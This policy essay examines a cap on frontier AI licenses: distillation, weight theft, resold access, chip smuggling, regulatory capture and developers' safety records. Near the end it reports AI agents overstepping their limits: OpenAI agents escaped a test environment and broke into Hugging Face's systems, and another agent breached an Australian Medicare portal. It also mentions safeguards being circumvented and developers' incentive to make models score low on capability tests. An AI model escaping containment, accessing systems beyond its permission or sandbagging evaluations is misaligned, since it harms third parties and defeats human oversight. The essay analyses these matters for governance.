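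Distillation is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. If each of the 151 million exchanges used 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the total at Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens would be about $3.6 million. Coding tasks can use far more tokens, but even ten times as many would cost $36 million, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's research spending in the four months before GPT-5. The distiller still needs enough chips to train its own model, so distillation is a channel for companies and governments, not individuals.

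Anthropic caught these campaigns by looking for huge volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a few valuable skills. It traced some accounts to particular researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic had counted more than 13 million exchanges by then, and nobody knows how many campaigns it missed.

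The nearest precedent for distillation is the diversion of prescription medicines. In both cases, a legal product is used in a way that the seller or the law forbids, and investigators have to infer the buyer's purpose from buying patterns. The DEA's signs of diversion also flag honest patients who pay in cash, and a university that tests a model with thousands of repetitive questions can look like it is distilling the model.

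Industry observers disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and one of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

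In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defenses. Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to its own design changes. K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it looks, since it is a further-trained version of K3 and Moonshot may have used data it had collected earlier. GLM-5.5 will be a better test of whether a developer can build a new flagship without that help.

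### Stolen weights and resold access

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up a few terabytes, small enough for one hard drive. The owner keeps the original, so the theft may go unnoticed if the thief uses the model privately. Selling it openly would be riskier, because a model's answers can reveal its origin.

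Public evidence on how well developers guard their weights is limited and old. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cited a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. No company then met level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and stopping a state would take a higher level. Developers may have improved their security since, but the weights have also become much more valuable. In the best-known leak, in 2023, somebody posted Meta's Llama weights online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

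A leaked model would spread like the designs for 3D-printed gun parts because each copy costs almost nothing, but running the largest models takes a rack of expensive chips. The US government created an export-control category for model weights in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Stealing weights is still a crime, and officials can still restrict a particular model, as the June order against Fable 5 shows.

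Reselling access takes much less skill than stealing weights. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so middlemen open accounts elsewhere and sell the use of them. One network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at a time, replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and mixed distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

Criminals also use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole a company's API key, the code that charges usage to its account, and used it for about three weeks.

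Anyone who can pay a middleman can use resold access. The buyer pays the ordinary price of the tokens plus the middleman's margin, or less if the account is stolen. Resold access is easier to detect than stolen weights because every request still passes through the developer's computers, but the developer has to recognize the real user behind an account that looks ordinary. The developer's safeguards also stay in place, whereas a thief could try to train them out of stolen weights. The closest precedent is the case of the Iowa police chief who misused his department's exemption to buy machine guns.

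### Chips smuggled or rented abroad

Foreign developers can buy some advanced American chips legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the computing power it sends will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, so the quota rises with domestic sales.

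Some companies get around the controls by smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Earlier that year the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At around $30,000 a chip, the Houston case involved about 5,000 chips, less than 4 percent of that middle estimate. Federal agents had seized a similarly small share of smuggled CFCs by early 1997.

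In a much larger suspected case, the Chinese company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Officials have not shown how many did.

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips, because export rules controlled where a chip went but not who used it remotely. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance from May that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses to receive advanced chips, wherever the subsidiaries are. The guidance still left Chinese companies free to rent chips owned by others. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August officials were mapping how Chinese companies rented chips, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.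 The New York Times later reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of this gap. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from circumventing controls through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing power, which equals roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centers count as one, and the requirement also applies if the chips' owner later changes how it uses them.

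Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Because officials fear that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will be sent on elsewhere, sales to those countries now also need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

Chinese companies had tried to reserve capacity before the rule arrived, three unnamed people told Reuters (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). Gun makers and hospitals also hurried to act before the rules that applied to them took effect.

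Prices for permitted and excluded buyers then diverged. Between the end of October and late November, the rent for one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, or about $63,000 a year, as data centers in Asia looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million earlier in November. A similar price gap made it profitable to smuggle CFCs. Rented chips should be easier to police than smuggled ones, because they stay in a known building whose owner has to bill someone, while a smuggled chip can end up in a data center that American inspectors are not allowed to enter.

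Losing rented chips could hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. If each new model comes out three months behind the frontier, the lag would grow to nine months before the next model appears with a release every six months, and to 15 months with a release every year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Experts told AFP that in the longer run the shortage gives China more reason to build its own advanced chips (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

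### Whether a government can see a training run

Belfield argues that frontier training is unusually easy to regulate because it takes enormous, expensive and visible equipment. A gun conversion device, by comparison, fits in a pocket. Many steps in making the chips are each controlled by one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods for nuclear programs each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. He expected regulators to deal with only five to ten of the world's largest companies, and projected that by 2030 the largest training run could need as much power as a city of a million people.

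Such a building is easy to find, but a regulator also has to know what the chips inside are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run would return its solution too late, so the auditor would learn that the chip was busy but not what it was computing.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the strongest model, argues that training a model to any fixed level of ability takes less and less equipment. The computation needed to train an image-recognition program to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, was trained on fewer than 400 chips in two months for less than $1 million. The essay concludes that licensing could at most "buy a few years of time" before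 so many people could train a dangerous model that no one could police them all.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the physical evidence of training could shrink. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 32,000 H200 chips running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed. They would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could train an equally capable model in 90 days with fewer chips. The 1.7-fold rate matches the image-recognition figure, and the other rates are assumptions.

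| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Until 3,200 chips are enough | Until 760 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

An operator could hide 3,200 chips among the ordinary work of a large data center, and the new American rule starts to apply at about 760. So both sides have a point. A regulator could probably detect frontier training runs for years to come, because the leading developers keep using more computation. But it would gradually lose the ability to detect the training of models as capable as today's best. That matters little for a cap that covers only models near the current frontier, but a great deal for one meant to keep a specific dangerous ability out of general use.

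Developers can also improve a model without repeating its initial training, the most visible step. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Anyone who downloads open weights can start from the finished model and may need far fewer chips to improve it. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic gains, or methods for spreading a training run across many sites, would weaken his case.

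### If the cap were international

An international cap would make the foreign models, now a legal substitute, illegal. Distillation would also lose its largest users if China agreed to enforce the cap on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. People would keep using weights they had already downloaded, but those weights would fall further behind the licensed models each year unless somebody secretly kept improving them.

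Belfield proposed an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, to monitor countries' rules for frontier AI. A chip agreement would support the agency by denying advanced chips to any country whose rules it had not certified. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would audit chip movements at random. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on countries that did not join.

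The chip agreement would be much less effective if a country that refused to join could make good chips at home, and current American restrictions encourage China to do that. Enforcement would also be harder than it was for CFCs, because inspectors could not rely on air samples. They would have to track chips and electricity use, and would need permission to enter the buildings.

Theft would matter more under an international cap. As long as customers can download a model that is three months behind the frontier, few have a reason to risk prison for a slightly better one. If every capable developer in the world needed a license, stolen weights and smuggled chips would be the main alternatives, and buyers would pay more for both. Belfield expects the whole international system to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear one did.

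### Which channel matters most under each cap

The table assumes a cap that applies only in the United States, with open-weight models still a few months behind.

| Cap on | Most important channel | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Foreign and open-weight models | Customers can buy from companies the cap doesn't cover |
| Models | Foreign and open-weight models | They keep improving while the list stays closed |
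| Training computation | Foreign developers, then chips rented abroad | Training can move to where the cap doesn't apply |
| Serving computation | Open-weight models on uncapped chips | Customers need more answers than licensed developers can supply |
| Customers | Resold access | Excluded customers want the restricted model itself |

A closed list of models would be the most exposed to unlicensed supply. If the United States had closed its list in December 2026 and Chinese developers had kept their pace, their open-weight models would have caught up with the listed ones within three to ten months and then passed them. The pace might slow, since developers learn less by distilling older models. Even so, license holders would lose their lead much sooner than New York's cab owners did.

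Under a cap on training computation, American companies could try to rent chips abroad. The November rule wouldn't stop them, because it covers customers based in China and other embargoed countries. The cap would therefore have to apply to American companies wherever they train. Distillation would also help unlicensed American developers, who wouldn't need fake accounts in another country and could more easily pass for ordinary customers.

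Even if a cap on the computation used to serve models covered every data center in the country, customers could send their requests to hosts abroad. A regulator could see large contracts with those hosts but could hardly inspect ordinary internet traffic for individual requests.

Middlemen would need time to set up resale under a cap on customers, and the restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days. A permanent list of approved customers would give them both that time and buyers with no prospect of legal access.

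## License holders: market power, lobbying and compliance

Unlicensed rivals would limit what frontier AI license holders could charge, but the holders would still gain from keeping the number of licenses small. Having few license holders would also change how a regulator deals with them.

### Who would be on the list

If the United States closed a registry of frontier developers today, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be on it under almost any definition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten. Each system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

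Which developers got the last places would depend on small details of the rule. On December 3, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models. A rule that admitted any developer within six months of the frontier would include Amazon by less than a week, while a five-month rule would exclude it.

The larger effect would be on companies that do not exist yet. A list of the companies able to build the best language models in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, would have left out Anthropic, which was a startup in 2021 and now leads the field.

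### The capture argument

Critics of licensing expect regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage, as Stigler thought industries usually do. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the lobbying for AI licenses as capture already under way. They expected licensed companies to gain power in later debates too, because those companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. They also thought that concentrating the market in a few companies would create risks. If thousands of products run on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rates badly may be rejected by every employer that uses it.

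Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves as chair of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. He drew on that experience to argue against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He recalled that the government had expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licenses, but the industry gradually used its economic power to persuade the government to weaken or drop those duties. Instead of licensing, Wheeler wanted a dedicated AI regulator with enforceable standards for everyone who offers AI.

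David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while companies with many small custom models cannot. He wrote this in a reply to Amodei's November plan, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks had earlier warned that "a DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues. He would rather rely on product liability to discipline developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

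Sacks's cost objection is much stronger against a low threshold than against licensing the leading companies, as a rough calculation shows. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it would be a small addition for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft bill, which Sacks attributes to Anthropic, would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Training a model at that threshold takes about 3,200 H200 chips for 90 days. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, that comes to about $21 million, so compliance would nearly double the cost.

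AI companies' political spending gives critics another reason for suspicion. Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic spent $3.13 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and OpenAI $2.99 million. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1.0 million, a record for each. These sums are tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. Election spending is larger. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that technology leaders have put tens of millions of dollars into political committees to influence AI policy.

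The two companies have not backed the same policy, however. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary. They argue that both companies profit anyway, because a public fight over safety advertises how powerful their products are. They may be right, but the same argument would apply to any position the companies took, so it cannot help anyone tell regulatory capture from sincere concern. Their broader worry about corporate money in elections does not depend on this argument.

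### Developers who ask for rules

Anthropic replies that its proposals mostly burden companies like itself. Its framework would require covered developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The government would rate and assign evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design rules that slow frontier developers and favor smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs.

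Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all must meet safety rules. This is a good answer to the claim that any licensing destroys competition, but the city does not cap the number of restaurants. Under a cap, a startup that outgrew an exemption for small companies would need a license, and if none were available it would have to stop growing, sell itself to a license holder or leave the country.

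At any one moment, a cap on licenses may exclude almost nobody, because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But once the list is full, the cap would shut out newcomers that could have raised the money by persuading investors, as Anthropic did.

A company's detailed proposals are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan describes how to block state laws in far more detail than the thresholds and tests that would make a federal system work. Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have also warned officials about powerful open-weight models, which compete with their own products.

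So far the companies have won little from Washington. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their warnings had met political intransigence, and by early December Congress had passed no new law. Divergent Compute suggested watching whether the government's secret definition of a covered model fell just above what smaller companies could build. Outsiders can't check that yet, but the reported exemption for cheaper open models favors the incumbents' competitors, which counts against regulatory capture.

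In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning that race set the pace. Amodei (2026) acknowledges part of this difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that Anthropic can pull rivals toward safer practices more strongly when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

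Influence can also come from access to officials. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, the company took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon develops its own models and has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so it had reasons both to hurt and to help the company. Its warning may have been right, but a small company with the same evidence would have had trouble reaching a cabinet member. Incumbent hospitals have a formal version of this advantage because they can object when a rival applies for a certificate of need.

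### Reopening a closed list

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If a tenth of the value of a company that size depended on a cap, reopening the list would cost its shareholders about $96 billion, roughly seven times the total value of New York's taxi medallions at $1 million each. Lobbying that reduced the chance of reopening by one percentage point would be worth almost $1 billion to them, enough to pay for about 150 years of federal lobbying at the rate Anthropic spent in early 2026.

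The one-tenth share is an invented figure. Under a national cap, the true share could be close to zero while open-weight models are only a few months behind. An international cap that kept out unlicensed rivals would be much harder to reopen.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would spread the loss more widely. Anyone who bought shares at a price that included the scarcity rent would be like a driver who bought a medallion in 2014. Most shareholders own other things too, so few would lose their life savings. But pension funds and employees with shares would give the companies many more allies against a change.

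Expiring licenses would reduce this problem, as they do in Singapore. A three-year license would suit AI better than it would suit a factory, because a frontier model loses most of its share of revenue within a year. The holder would have time to release several models before the license expired. Data centers last longer, but an owner who lost a license could rent the chips to someone else.

A set-aside for newcomers is harder to design when there are few licenses. EPA reserved less than 3 percent of its refrigerant allowances for newcomers and companies it had missed. With five frontier licenses, the smallest possible set-aside is one license, or 20 percent of the total. The regulator would also have to judge an applicant that had never trained a frontier model and so could not show how it handled the risks. The regulator could issue a provisional license for a limited amount of computation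 and extend the license after tests. The set-aside would have to recur, because a one-time set-aside, like EPA's for new importers, would shut out later newcomers.

### Banks with something to lose

The strongest argument for valuable licenses comes from banking. Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks, because insured depositors do not demand more interest from a risky bank. The owners keep the profit if a risk pays off, while the insurer covers much of the loss if it doesn't. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley asked why American banks had rarely failed for decades under this system but often failed in the 1980s.

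His answer was franchise value, meaning what a bank's charter was worth to its owner. Governments had long limited who could open a bank and where it could open branches, which made charters valuable. An owner who gambled and failed would lose the charter. As states relaxed the limits and other financial companies began to compete, charters lost value, and owners had less reason to be careful.

Keeley tested this on large American bank holding companies. He measured market power by comparing a bank's market value with the value of the assets on its books. Banks with more market power by this measure held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors considered them safer.

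Later studies partly support him. In *Banks with Something to Lose* (1996), Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan found that American banks with higher franchise value held more capital and took less risk in their lending. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina reported in 2013 that Spanish banks with more power to set loan prices had fewer bad loans, but they found no link between bad loans and the number and size of banks in a market.

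These are mostly correlations, and good management could make a bank both valuable and safe. Jayaratne and Strahan found that after American states let banks open branches statewide, loan losses and operating costs fell sharply, although the banks lost some protection from competitors. Boyd and De Nicoló explained in 2005 how market power can increase risk. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks.

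The Spanish result is the most relevant to a cap on the number of AI developers. It suggests that banks are careful because they have profits to protect, not simply because they have few competitors. A cap would give license holders little profit to protect if they still competed fiercely or lost customers to foreign models.

A bank that makes reckless loans may go bankrupt even if no regulator notices, but an AI developer that skips a safety test may lose nothing while someone else suffers the harm. The developer's license gives it a reason to avoid only the violations that the regulator is likely to detect and punish. A developer that expects to earn more by releasing its next model first also has a reason to hurry, unlike a bank with a local monopoly.

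The incentive to comply weakens further as a license nears expiry. If a license brings in $1 billion a year, a holder with one month left has only about $83 million to lose. The regulator could correct this by promising renewal to holders with a clean record, but then the same companies would tend to keep the licenses.

### Too few to punish

The threat of losing a license cannot deter misconduct if the holder doubts that the regulator would ever revoke it. This problem arose in American auditing after 2002, when the number of large firms fell from five to four.

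In June 2002 a federal jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing the investigation into its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed the year before. Federal rules bar convicted firms from auditing public companies, and Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, gave up its licenses. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had gone out of business.

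That August, KPMG, another of the large firms, admitted to the Justice Department that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, which produced at least $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients. Prosecutors charged the firm but agreed to drop the case if it paid $456 million and met certain conditions until the end of 2006. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organization can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. At the time, four firms audited nearly all of the largest American companies, and a conviction would probably have left three.

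KPMG had also cooperated and changed its leadership, so the number of firms was not the only reason for leniency. The penalty was large, but people in the industry could see that the government was unwilling to lose another firm.

How a cap affects compliance depends on the value of a license and the chance of losing it. If V is the value, p the chance that the regulator detects a violation and q the chance that it then revokes the license, the expected loss from breaking a rule is p × q × V. Suppose the regulator detects half of all violations (this figure and those below are invented).

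| Number of licenses | Value of each (V) | Chance of revocation after detection (q) | Expected loss from a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 billion | 80% | $400 million |
| 5 | $4 billion | 40% | $800 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 5% | $250 million |

Cutting the number of licenses from ten to five makes holders more careful, because each license gains more in value than the threat of revocation loses in credibility. A further cut to two makes them less careful. Nobody knows where the turning point would be for AI, but it depends on how much losing one supplier would hurt customers.

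The June withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests that officials are still willing to act against a leading developer. Most of the programmers in Hua's study returned to an older model, so the disruption to customers was small. It would be greater if hospitals, banks and government offices came to depend on one company. Kahn notes that by August the British government was studying the economic damage that losing access to American frontier models would cause.

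A regulator can avoid the all-or-nothing choice by using smaller penalties. It can suspend particular models, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's, fine the company, or forbid new training until the company fixes a fault. EPA takes allowances from violators and gives them to competitors, which keeps the total supply unchanged. An AI regulator whose cap limited computation could do the same, but a license to develop models cannot be divided this way.

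### The rush before a deadline

An AI cap that exempted existing models or developers would give companies a reason to qualify before the deadline. Gun makers worked overtime before the 1986 deadline, and New York drivers rushed to get electric-car plates before the 2023 one. If a place on the list were worth $4 billion, as in the earlier example with a 20 percent yearly chance that protection ends, a company could spend $500 million on a model that no customer wanted and still come out $3.5 billion ahead.

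The rush would be worse in AI, because developers would probably save time by testing less. A rule meant to improve safety could then permanently permit the models that developers had tested least. Developers could also copy the gun makers who registered loose parts. A training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, and a developer could register each one at almost no cost, then later choose the most useful to develop further.

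Short notice before closing a registry of AI models would help limit a rush to register. Gun makers had less than six weeks before their registry closed. A 90-day AI training run could not start and finish in that time, so only companies with runs already under way could hurry to finish before the deadline.

The regulator could also prevent the rush by setting the baseline at a past date, as EPA did when it based CFC allowances on 1986 volumes. This works well in an industry that changes slowly. In AI, a year-old baseline would reward companies that had since fallen behind and exclude some that had caught up, and even one a few months old could do so. Choosing between a rush and an outdated list is therefore harder for AI than it was for refrigerants.

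### When an update becomes a new model

The holder of a listed AI model could keep improving it, as the owner of a registered machine gun can, and the regulator would have to decide when the changes had made it a new model.

The strictest rule would freeze the model's parameters, which would also stop the developer from fixing faults. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observed that developers already change their models' parameters almost weekly to add features or correct bugs. If a regulator needed 60 days to review each weekly version, it would have about nine reviews in progress at once for every model, and the developer would have made eight newer versions by the time each one was approved.

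A limit on the computation used for updates would be looser. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use such a limit to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for it, usually one third of the computation used to train the original. If a regulator applied that threshold separately to each update of a listed model, a developer could make four updates of 30 percent each, using more computation than the original training did, without creating a "new" model. Counting all the updates together would close this gap, but a developer that had used up its allowance could no longer fix a dangerous fault by retraining.

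Counting computation is difficult, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions. A regulator would have to decide whether to include computation used to generate synthetic training data, or used in a run that failed and restarted. It would also have to decide what to do when a covered model helps discover a more efficient design for its successor, since the successor may be stronger yet need so little computation that it falls below the threshold.

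The computation used to train a model also predicts its ability less well than it once did. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved mainly through a later stage of training and by spending more time on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in the California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Under a closed list, a holder could therefore make a listed model considerably more capable by letting it work longer on each question, without changing the model.

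Testing a model's abilities would measure the result directly. The regulator could let a listed model change freely as long as it stayed below fixed scores on dangerous tasks, such as writing exploits. Developers would have a reason to make their models score low, so the regulator would have to run the tests itself. The rule would also have to cover the tools around the model, since changing them can add dangerous abilities.

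Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem by regulating large developers instead of individual models. The rules would apply to any company that spent a certain amount a year on AI research or computation, and would cover its security and internal use of AI as well as its products. They do not propose limiting the number of companies. If a government added a cap, nobody would need to decide when an update became a new model, but each license would cover everything the holder ever built and would gain value with every improvement.

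### How developers have kept their promises

A licensing regime that capped the number of licenses would depend on the same few companies to report their own risks and accidents. Their record under existing laws and voluntary commitments is mixed, and they did not risk losing a frontier license in any of these cases.

Anthropic's risk reports have had the most detailed outside review. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

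METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of Anthropic's report that was less certain than the public one. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

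METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

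The dispute over the August report was about a small difference near a threshold that Anthropic had set itself. Anthropic's public statement was not clearly false, but it left out a doubt that mattered to anyone relying on the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic changed the threshold between the two reports, according to the list of changes in its *Risk Report* (2026).

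Readers cannot fully check METR's judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and it would also apply to a licensing agency, which could read everything but would have to ask the public and excluded applicants to trust its decisions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR review it, since a company that admitted no outside reviewers would have no such findings against it.

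OpenAI's record concerns accidents. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In July some of its agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold while it added safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) noted in August that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures of this kind in the preceding weeks.

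OpenAI was much slower to tell a government that one of its agents had caused harm. The agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic's proposed 15-day limit would have expired by mid-July.

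European law already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, involving the software distribution service RubyGems. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The legal definition of a reportable incident is unclear, so OpenAI may not have broken the law. Even a valuable license would have the same weakness if its conditions were equally vague.

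Voluntary commitments have been easier to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. That is a serious argument for dropping such a promise, but also for binding every developer at once, which Amodei now wants Congress to do.

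Anthropic has since pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. The company had no obligation to slow down, chose the length of the delay, and could have ended it at any time. A license could make such a pause a condition that the holder could not drop on its own, although the regulator could still waive it, as the FCC did with broadcasters' duties.
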